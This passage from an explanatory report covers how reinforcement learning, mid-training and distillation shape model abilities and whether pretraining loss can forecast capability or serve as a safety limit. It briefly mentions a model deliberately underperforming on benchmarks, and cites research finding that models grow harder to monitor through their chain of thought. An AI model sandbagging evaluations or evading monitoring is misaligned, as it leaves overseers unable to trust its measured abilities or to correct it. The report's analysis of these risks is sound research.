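| 700 successes in 1,024 | Demonstration-covered elicitation | Amplification | A few good examples |
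| 3 successes, all steps reliable | Tail reweighting | Amplification | RL on the whole task |
| No success, all steps reliable | Barrier-crossing discovery | Composition-limited | Worked examples, or RL on shorter versions first |
| No success, recipe uses a measure the model has never met | Unsupported, in practice | Acquisition-limited | Teaching the measure, or a tool to look it up |

With 3 successes in 1,024 attempts, about one group of eight answers in 43 contains a success, so reinforcement learning on the whole task is slow but has some successes to reinforce. For a model with no successes, it would probably waste computing time. A developer could instead reward that model for scaling and converting alone, and add the cupboard once it does that well. SFT on fifty worked solutions from a stronger model might achieve the same. If either method brings the model to 60 percent, it has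 created the ability relative to a budget of 1,024 attempts. Fine-tuning the model in the second row on its own three successes would only elicit the ability.

### Who sets the budget

An obvious objection is that the same training can count as creating an ability or eliciting one, depending on how many attempts the model is allowed. In an example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a model that gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time completes the whole task in 0.24 percent of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 70 percent for each step and 17 percent for the whole task. The paper counts a task as out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3 percent, a limit it derives from seeing no success in 128 attempts, so by its standard the training created an ability. But before that training, the model already had a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once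 in 128 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 1,024, so with the larger budget the training only elicited the ability.

No budget of attempts is built into the model, as the complaint says, but some budgets are more relevant than others because someone has to make the attempts and check the results. A user who can check 100 answers is very unlikely to find a correct one if the model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts. A developer whose training run samples millions of answers can find those successes and train the model to produce them often, as happened with Gemma. The ability is then new to the user, even though it was already there for the developer to elicit. A forecaster needs the developer's budget to predict what the next round of training will do, and the user's budget to judge what people can do with the model today.

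A researcher can also report the success rates before and after training, along with the limits on tokens and tools, without saying whether training added an ability. This is better wherever someone can measure the rates, but it fails for very rare successes, which are the cases in dispute.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid counting attempts by measuring how much information fine-tuning puts into a model. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, and subtract the loss that the finished model would have on as many new ones:

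EDL = ∑ᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

If encoding the first three answers takes 3, 2 and 1 bits, and each later answer takes 0.5, the same as new examples at the end of training, the model has absorbed 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5 bits. Eliciting an existing ability should take few bits, and teaching a new one should take many. Donoway and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while installing a missing one takes more information. But someone still has to choose the threshold between few and many bits. The measure also depends on the training algorithm and assumes a set of correct answers to learn from, so it does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, which has only rewards.

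### From toy tasks to frontier models

The letter-language result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward only ever repeats methods from the training data. But experiments on invented tasks can't show how often it goes beyond those methods in the largest models, or for which abilities.

The larger scale of a leading company's training has mixed effects on whether reinforcement learning adds an ability. The company's model has been trained on far more text than any of these models, so it will more often have both the pieces of a task and some experience of combining them. That makes pure amplification more likely in well-documented fields, but in other fields it gives reinforcement learning more to build on. The company's training runs are also much longer than 150 updates and can produce successes that a small experiment would miss. Two of the three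 models in Qu's test learned nothing when they started out knowing F and G separately, but this is poor evidence that a large run would also have failed.

Real tasks are also harder to break into steps. The problems built from F and G contain no other operations, and a program can check every intermediate string. Finding a software flaw has no agreed list of steps, and two experts might do it quite differently, so a low score for primitive coverage could simply mean that the researcher chose the wrong steps. Checking whether a method appeared in pretraining would require searching the company's own data and deciding how similar a training example must be to count. Qu leaves mathematics, programming and larger models to future work. In a useful trial in those areas, a company would record both measurements before a large reinforcement learning run and publish them with the results.

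## Where the borders between stages blur

A forecaster who wants to count only pretraining needs a rule for where it ends. The rule could go by order, so that everything up to the finished base model counts. It could go by objective, so that all training on the next-token loss counts. Or it could go by data, so that training counts if it uses text people wrote for their own purposes, rather than material someone prepared for training models. For InstructGPT, the three rules drew nearly the same line, apart from some ordinary text that OpenAI mixed into its RL. They disagree about many newer practices:

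| Practice | What goes in | What training optimises | Counts as pretraining by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Selected problems and worked reasoning | Next-token loss | Order, objective |
| RL on a half-pretrained model | Problems with checkable answers | Reward for correct answers | Order |
| Reinforcement pretraining | Web pages and textbooks | Reward for predicting the text | Order, data |
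| Pretraining on model-written text | Output of an RL-trained model | Next-token loss | Order, objective |
| Distillation | A stronger model's solutions | Next-token loss | Objective |
| Updating a released model | New documents | Next-token loss | Objective, data |

### Dividing a budget between mid-training and RL

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested what mid-training contributes in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million weights only on artificial arithmetic word problems. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems that take 2 to 10 operations. Mid-training and RL both used mostly problems of 11 to 14 operations, so the two stages differed in objective but not in subject matter. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

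Splitting a fixed budget between the two stages requires an exchange rate. A network with P weights needs about 2P arithmetic operations to read or write a token and another 4P to learn from it, so mid-training costs 6P per token. In GRPO, the model writes each token (2P), a reference copy reads it (2P), and the model trains on it (6P). That makes 10P, or 5/3 as much. In equivalent mid-training tokens, RL therefore costs

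T_RL = (5/3) × N × r × L

where N is the number of problems, r is the number of answers to each (6 here) and L is the length of a problem and its answer (2,048 tokens). A budget of 4.2 billion tokens pays for 8,000 steps of mid-training, or 200 steps of RL, or 1,600 of mid-training and 160 of RL.

At every budget, spending 20 percent on RL gave the best one-attempt score on problems of 11 to 14 operations. Spending 80 percent on RL gave the best one-attempt score on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which no training stage had included. In the main comparison, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on these harder problems. But RL alone did best on the harder problems with 128 attempts per problem and a budget of at least 8.4 billion tokens.

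A developer could describe the same training run in two ways. Any gain from mid-training counts towards pretraining if the "base model" is the model after mid-training, but towards the later stages if it is the model before mid-training.

Another of their experiments makes it even harder to divide the credit between stages. Pretraining included zoo problems of up to 20 operations, but school problems of only two operations. RL then covered both settings equally, again with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data, RL could not extend the model's skill to longer school problems, but at 1 percent it succeeded even at 20 operations. The ability depended on both stages, since RL worked only after a small change in the pretraining data.

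The best split between pretraining and RL also changes with scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed budgets between the two stages for models with 20 million to 680 million weights. For the smallest model, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew, so a ratio that works in a small run may be wrong for a large one.

### RL before pretraining has finished

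RL can begin long before pretraining ends. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and trained those copies with RL on school mathematics. RL raised the GSM8K score of a copy pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. Some runs on such early copies failed to improve, and that figure excludes them. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions. RL was less effective on harder competition problems until the team added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining.

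RL on these copies also raised the share of GSM8K problems solved within 32 attempts, whereas RL after SFT slightly lowered it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL, causes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported. This is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where RL followed directly on the base model. Thirty-two attempts may have been too few to show the narrowing, since base models often caught up only with more attempts. Another possible explanation is that Yue and colleagues' Qwen base models had already been through mid-training on worked solutions, which would have had some of the same effects as SFT. Zhang and colleagues cite mid-training as a likely reason why Qwen models respond to RL better than Llama models do.

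RL and SFT can share a single training step. Bansal and colleagues computed one update from each and applied the average of the two, so nobody can say which stage a given change to the weights belongs to. The resulting model solved more problems within 32 attempts than models trained with any other recipe that used one worked solution per problem, but fewer at the first attempt.

Reinforcement pretraining keeps ordinary text and changes the objective. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a short thought c before predicting the next token xₜ of a document. The reward is the improvement in the prediction:

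r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p̄ is a running average of the model's recent versions, and it predicts without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the true token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over the text, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss, so this form of RL optimizes the same quantity as pretraining. But the method has no ordinary next-token loss, and the model learns only through the tokens of its thoughts.

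After this training, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 36.0 percent on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 percent after next-token training on the same text. The gap narrowed after both versions received identical post-training, when they averaged 42.5 and 39.9 percent. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method still did better when the next-token run used 35 times as much data so that both runs used equal computing.

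In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward of 1 for a correct next-token prediction and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, they started from a model that had already learned from R1's solutions, so their "pretraining" came after what most developers would call post-training. They also trained another copy of the model on the same mathematical text with the ordinary next-token loss. On 200 test questions, the starting model scored 51 percent, the copy trained with the reward scored 56 percent, and the copy trained with the ordinary loss scored 11 percent. Both copies were trained at the same point and on the same data, so neither the rule based on order nor the one based on data could have predicted the difference.

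Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, moved the components of RLHF into pretraining. They used a finished assistant to rewrite the next 128 tokens of a document, then judge the original, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. That model learned from the judgements with DPO. In one version it started from random weights, so it never went through a stage of plain next-token prediction.

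### RL results passed on as text

Rejection fine-tuning applies the next-token loss to a model's own correct answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show how close this is to RL. Let s(x) be the model's chance of answering problem x correctly, which is the sum of p(y | x) over all correct answers y. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to the weights gives

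∇ log s(x) = E[∇ log p(y | x)], with y drawn from the model's correct answers

The right-hand side is the direction in which next-token training on those answers would move the weights. RL that maximises log s(x) is therefore next-token training on a data set that the model keeps regenerating. The identity does not cover every kind of RL. GRPO, for example, also makes failed answers less likely, which mattered a lot in the letter-language experiment.

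Song and colleagues used the identity to train a model on ordinary text, worked solutions and its own answers in one program, in proportions that changed over time. In trials on reasoning puzzles with a model of 124 million weights, the best mixed runs ended up more accurate than the best run in separate stages. Separate stages did better at intermediate training budgets. They also did better on the basic puzzles just before RL began, so anyone choosing a method from a test at that point would have chosen the one that ended up less accurate.

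Model-written reasoning can enter training as early as pretraining, which *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes as one of the primary uses of such data. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues pretrained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One model had no special reasoning data, while the others took a fifth of their tokens from questions with worked answers, some written by strong teacher models. The reasoning data gave an advantage that lasted through SFT and RL, ending at 19 percent on expert-level tests, and more SFT did not let the model without it catch up. Adding a small set of high-quality reasoning to a large, varied one barely changed the base model's scores but produced another 4 percent gain after SFT, which a forecaster who tested only the base models would have missed.

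Tan and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to insert thoughts into pretraining text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this text, first with the next-token loss and then with RL, before a final round of RL on mathematics. The model averaged 38 percent on five reasoning tests, compared with 12 percent for the same base model given only the final round. The researchers attribute the gain to introducing reasoning earlier, but some of it probably came from copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

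### Training in rounds and after release

Post-training now has many rounds. In the typical recipe that Lambert describes, the model writes new answers, another model scores them, the developer trains on the results, and the cycle repeats. Recipes with specialist models, such as those for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, finish with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and training moves its probability for each token towards a specialist's. This differs from both imitating a fixed text and rewarding a result. Much of the RL behind the final model's abilities took place in other models, so counting only the final model's own RL would understate the total.

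Companies disclose the outline of such recipes more readily than the amounts. Lambert reproduces a chart from Microsoft AI showing how long its RL attempts take. The median attempt takes 7 minutes in mathematics and science, compared with 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering. Akter and colleagues note that developers say less about mid-training than about post-training. Outsiders can therefore often list a closed model's training stages but not say how much each contributed.

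Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can extend its abilities even when every update uses the next-token loss. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) used this method to train models to solve harder addition problems than they had started with. Larger pretrained models improved faster. Agents can also learn without any reward, from records of what happened when they acted. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) found that agents that started with this training scored higher after the same amount of RL, and called it a "mid-training bridge".

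Training can continue after release. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that initial training and later retraining change a model by the same mechanism and differ only in purpose and data. If a model's weights are public, other people can retrain it without the original developer. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes an automated system that diagnoses a model's errors, prepares data and retrains the model. Across 11 tasks, it raised scores by an average of 18 points for base models and 12 points for instruction-tuned models, within 24 hours and with computing power equivalent to eight NVIDIA H20 processors. A forecast about an open model therefore has to allow for what other people will train it to do.

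### A small model taught by an RL-trained one

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by fine-tuning a base model, Qwen2.5-14B, on solutions from R1, with no RL on the small model. Dong and colleagues tested how well both models predict the next token of competition mathematics, leaving out the most predictable tokens. The base model was right 41.9 percent of the time and the distilled model 41.6 percent, so by this measure fine-tuning on R1's solutions had not improved it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the distilled model scored 48.4 percent when it answered directly and 68.9 percent when it reasoned first. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the base model also gains from reasoning first, so the fine-tuning may not account for the whole 20-point gain.

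The distilled model, like model B in the forecasting-tournament example, was trained only with an autoregressive objective, but it learned to reason at length by imitating a model that had acquired this behavior through RL.

A forecaster who counted only the small model's own training would see almost no reason for it to improve. Suppose its pretraining covered 10 trillion tokens and R1's solutions came to 4 billion. At six operations per weight per token, pretraining would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations and fine-tuning 3.4 × 10²⁰, or 0.04 percent as much. A plot of ability against training compute would show a jump in ability with almost no added compute. It would leave out R1's RL and the compute R1 spent writing solutions, including any that DeepSeek threw away. The forecaster also couldn't use the plot to predict the next jump, because a stronger teacher could improve the same base model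 again without any change to its pretraining.

Adding all of R1's training to the small model's total would overcorrect, because many small models can learn from the same solutions, and each additional one requires only its own training. The teacher's training matters most to a forecast of when an ability will first exist. Once a capable teacher exists, a forecast of how soon many people will have the ability depends more on who can get its solutions and how much it costs to train on them.

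An experiment could estimate how much of the small model's ability came from RL. A researcher would train one copy of the small model on R1's solutions and another on correct solutions to the same problems from the base model that DeepSeek turned into R1. If the first copy did better, RL would have improved the solutions themselves. The base model might fail to solve some problems even in thousands of attempts. On those problems, the small model would be learning from solutions that, in practice, only RL had made available.

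## Forecasting from pretraining loss alone

Forecasters like to track a model's error in predicting text, usually as pretraining loss, the average error of a base model on unseen text. This error can stay the same when a model gains an ability. DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-weight model had learned to reason at length, yet it predicted competition mathematics text no better than its base model did. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and to help set safety limits. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with data showing how much the measure leaves out.

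### What makes loss easy to forecast

Loss averages over a very large number of predictions, so luck on a few tokens hardly affects it, and nobody has to judge whether an answer deserves credit. It also changes gradually with the size of a training run. If a developer keeps its methods fixed and increases only the training compute C, the loss usually follows a curve of the form

L(C) = c + aC⁻ᵇ

Here c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because some of any text is unpredictable. The developer estimates all three constants from a few small runs, then uses the curve to estimate the final loss of a larger one. Suppose c is 0.60, the smallest run has a loss of 1.00, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above c. Three successive tenfold increases would then bring the loss to 0.92, 0.86 and 0.80. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report describes predicting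 GPT-4's final loss this way from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The test text for both this prediction and Pachocki's figures came from OpenAI's own code.

A developer can measure pretraining loss before SFT, RLHF or RLVR begins, so the forecaster needs no information about those stages. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for tasks such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

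Loss also reflects improvements that a count of arithmetic operations doesn't capture, since better data or a better network design gives a lower loss for the same compute. The difference can be large. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had tended to assume.

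Model size is a poor substitute too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same data. Models with equal loss performed similarly on a range of tasks, whether they reached that loss through size or longer training. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise.

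### From a loss to an ability

Those thresholds are useful only once someone has found them. If every existing model fails a task, nobody can calculate from the loss curve where success will begin.

One problem is that loss is an average. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a difficult inference, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 1 percent to 50 percent. The average loss falls by 0.001 × ln 50, or about 0.004. It would fall by about the same amount if the model learned no new inference but improved slightly on every token, say from 50 percent to 50.2 percent. Du and colleagues' models shared the same data, tokenization and design, so they probably improved at things in much the same order. Models from different companies, or from the same company three years apart, may improve in different orders.

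Researchers can also fit a formula directly to task scores, without using pretraining loss. Ramapuram and Krajewski (2025) did this at Apple for models with up to 17 billion weights, and also modeled the gain from repeated attempts. Their approach needs scores that already vary between small models, so it doesn't help forecast the first successful attack of a new kind, when every earlier model has scored zero.

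The text used to measure loss also matters. Adding more code to the training data will probably lower a model's loss on code, but may not improve its knowledge of virology. Loss on biology papers would be a better guide to biological misuse than loss on OpenAI's software, though it would still measure how well a model predicts papers rather than how much it helps someone do laboratory work.

### Pachocki's case for perplexity

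Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a network to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a token to which a model gives probability p can be stored in about log₂(1/p) bits. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token reduces the storage needed for 1,000 tokens from about 1,310 bits to about 1,100. If Pachocki is right, the loss tracks how much intelligence the network has, while RL, tools and long reasoning affect how much of it a user gets.

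Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes a similar view of what each training stage contributes. Raschka also stresses that the loss measures prediction rather than task success, and finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

OpenAI tested the base versions of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from its internal source code and reported their log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

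These differences look small. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37 percent (the geometric mean, e^(−0.99)). Losses of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.69 correspond to 40, 47 and 50 percent. It would have been hard to guess that a rise from 40 to 47 percent on OpenAI's code would accompany new mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. The phrase "further transformative capabilities" is open to the same complaint, because it is too broad to help a forecaster decide whether to worry about cyberattacks or pathogens.

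The models that produced the mathematics presumably also had post-training and time to reason, so the 0.76 threshold may hold only for models with similar post-training and reasoning time. A base model with the same loss in 2023 might not have produced any such mathematics.

As Kaplan summarises the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. According to the article, chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the measure leaves out whatever a model gains by thinking before it answers. thezvi reports that OpenAI admits its held-out test set is small.

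### The fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. thezvi infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed that progress. The loss began to fall again, quickly, from GPT-5.3 onwards.

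METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measured the change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

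The forecast depends heavily on which line is used. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier rate and between four and ten months at four to ten times that rate. But the earlier progress was too uneven to be much of a trend. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which is more than the fitted line falls in three years, and then the loss plateaued. Loss is predictable from scale when a developer keeps the same methods, but it is much harder to predict by date, because nobody outside the company knows when it will start a larger training run or find a better method.

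One possible cause of the fall is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does some of it. If so, the new rate could continue or increase. thezvi sees the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating, and Pachocki considers a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks a more ordinary explanation should be the default. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that the next big step came five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. So OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used computing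 power it already had but couldn't previously use well, though gw doesn't claim to know that this happened.

Some of the fall seems to be a return to a level reached earlier. By thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. If gw is right, the decline should slow once the backlog of ideas and computing power runs out, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the steep decline will predict dangerous abilities too early.

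The third possibility is that the measurement is faulty. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. In particular, GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 of the old tokens or 950 of the new ones. At 0.91 per token, GPT-4 has a total loss of 910 on the file. A model that predicts the file equally well with the new tokens has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token, so it looks worse. An uncorrected change could have hidden an improvement in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not by itself explain a sharp fall two years later, unless the tokens changed again in the opposite direction.

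Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply, helps a little. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's account of OpenAI, but some real acceleration at both companies is still possible. The two companies used different test data, so only the slopes are comparable. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better use of each operation, which is what forecasters most need to know before extrapolating the trend.

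### When loss and capability disagree

If a lower loss meant a proportionally more capable model, the break in early 2026 should also appear in models' test results. METR checked two capability indexes, each of which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found no matching break in either its own index or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll reports, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens. They suggest that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and that OpenAI's models may have differed over time in how much of their capability came from lower loss and how much from better token use.

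Kaplan's comparison supports the general idea. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the index, warns that these scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because the internal and public data overlap so little. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

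| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, yet both reasoning models have higher AECI scores. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. A forecaster extrapolating from those two models would have expected o3, whose loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, to score less than one point higher than GPT-4o, but it scored 22 points higher.

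Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale RL, which raised capability scores a lot but barely changed loss.

However, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from RL alone. Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the o1 and o3 models reason at length before they answer, so training and run-time compute changed together. Suppose GPT-4o would have scored 130 if given as many tokens as o1, and o1 would have scored 132 if held to GPT-4o's usual length. RL would then add 5 points with short answers and 12.5 with long ones. No single figure is correct, because RL teaches a model to make good use of the extra tokens. Measuring the missing scores would require testing both models under both limits.

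Other differences could also contribute. o1 may have had new mid-training or fine-tuning on worked solutions, neither of which would necessarily affect its loss on OpenAI's code. The 3-point gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet probably came from some change in training, since neither model had the extended reasoning mode that Anthropic introduced with 3.7. That change could have been better SFT data as easily as RL. And because most benchmarks in such an index allow one attempt, a higher score may reflect more reliable use of abilities the base model already had.

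So the figures refute the idea that a forecaster can tell from loss what the finished model can accomplish, though not Pachocki's claim that later methods mostly harness what pretraining learned. OpenAI built a product with a capability score of 127 from a base model with a loss of 0.904, and the next year, with little change in the loss, it built another that scored 149. Loss and capability can also improve together. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 had both a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

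### Whether a limit on loss would work

Loss is harder to use as a limit than as a research tool, because a limit gives developers a reason to influence the number. Kaplan objects that training details and test format can change the loss.

A developer trying to stay under a capability limit would want its loss to look high. Suppose that in some context one token follows 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. Its average loss there is 0.33. If the developer flattens the model's output to 75 and 25 percent, the loss rises to 0.40. Anyone can recover the original probabilities by squaring the flattened ones and rescaling them, so the model has lost no ability. Yet the increase of 0.07 is as large as the gap between 0.76, the loss at which Pachocki reports new mathematics, and 0.69, the loss at which he expects the next transformative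 abilities.

An inspector could defeat this trick by sharpening or flattening the probabilities to minimize the loss before recording it. A developer could also hold back some of its best data until mid-training and report the loss from before that stage. This would be harder to prevent, because companies can choose which version to call the base model. Testing the finished assistant instead would not help much, because post-training can worsen a model's calibration, as it did for GPT-4, and so raise its loss without making it less able.

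The best reply is that every available measure has this weakness. A company that wanted to look less capable could also deliberately underperform on benchmarks, or let its model do so. thezvi suggests that loss figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because the path within one family of models matters most. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, calls perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Manipulation seems manageable when companies want to cooperate and give outside inspectors access to every saved version of a model, but a company determined to evade the limit could manipulate the loss figure too easily.

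Kaplan also objects that, even if every company reported honestly, a limit on loss would push development towards RL, which may be the more dangerous route. In the figures above, loss fell by only 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3, so that move would have used up very little of what a limit allowed.

Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since it would base the limits on loss "and other measurements". There is also reason to expect RL at a fixed loss to run into difficulty, because in the toy experiments it built new methods only from parts that earlier training had supplied, and a base model that is no better at prediction may not supply many new parts.

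Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates how much progress continues without better pretraining. It finds that, among open reasoning models, the ECI score at a fixed base-model perplexity rises 52 percent as fast as the score of the best open models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). The result is about the same whether perplexity is measured on code, web text or other pretraining data. If it carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval).

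Ivanov thinks this transfer is far from certain. Under a cap, companies would move money and staff from pretraining into RL, so progress might be faster than the estimate. It might also be slower, because many open models learn from solutions written by stronger models, some of which had better pretraining, and a cap that applied to everyone would eventually stop the supply of better-pretrained models to learn from. Even on Ivanov's central estimate, a forecaster could not assume that a capped model's abilities had stopped growing.

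It is also unclear whether RL is riskier than pretraining. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower perplexity improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, that RL can increase its control over the steps it does write, and that both changes make the model harder to monitor.

Anthropic's alternative, oaoage reports, is to track three quantities together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep supporting outside evaluators. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says a firm science of alignment does not yet exist. A capability index would have shown the gains of o1 and o3, but only after OpenAI had trained them.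 A developer can estimate a planned model's loss before paying for the run, but to estimate its capability, the developer would also need to predict what RL and longer reasoning will add.

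## Forecasting with reinforcement learning and run-time compute included

A finished model's capabilities depend on the quality of the base model, the amount of RL it receives and the run-time compute it spends on each task. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so it reflects only the base model. A forecaster who also counts RL and run-time compute needs to know how much each one adds and whether its effect depends on the other inputs. Small experiments measure part of this fairly precisely, but for the largest models, outsiders have only a few published charts and the history of capability indexes.

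### A joint law for pretraining and RL

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess because the training runs take little compute and a program can check every move. The team pretrained small networks from scratch on human games from the website Lichess, then used SFT to train them to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. In the RL stage, the networks solved chess puzzles, earning a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. The team removed every pretraining game that passed through a position from the puzzles, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

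The researchers varied model size, pretraining and RL across 36 runs, then fitted the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the network solves at the first attempt, and L is its pretraining loss on unseen human games. N is the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on RL. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The term f(L) is the value of R when C equals C₀, and g is the change in R for each tenfold increase in C.

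With the published constants, f(L) is about 0.031 + 130e^(−12.85L). After 10²⁰ operations of RL, a network with a loss of 0.55 should solve about 14 percent of the puzzles, one with a loss of 0.50 about 24 percent, and one with a loss of 0.45 about 43 percent. Pretraining also makes RL more productive. Each time the researchers refitted the formula without one of the model sizes, ten times more pretraining data raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. A forecaster who estimated the two stages separately and added the results would miss this interaction.

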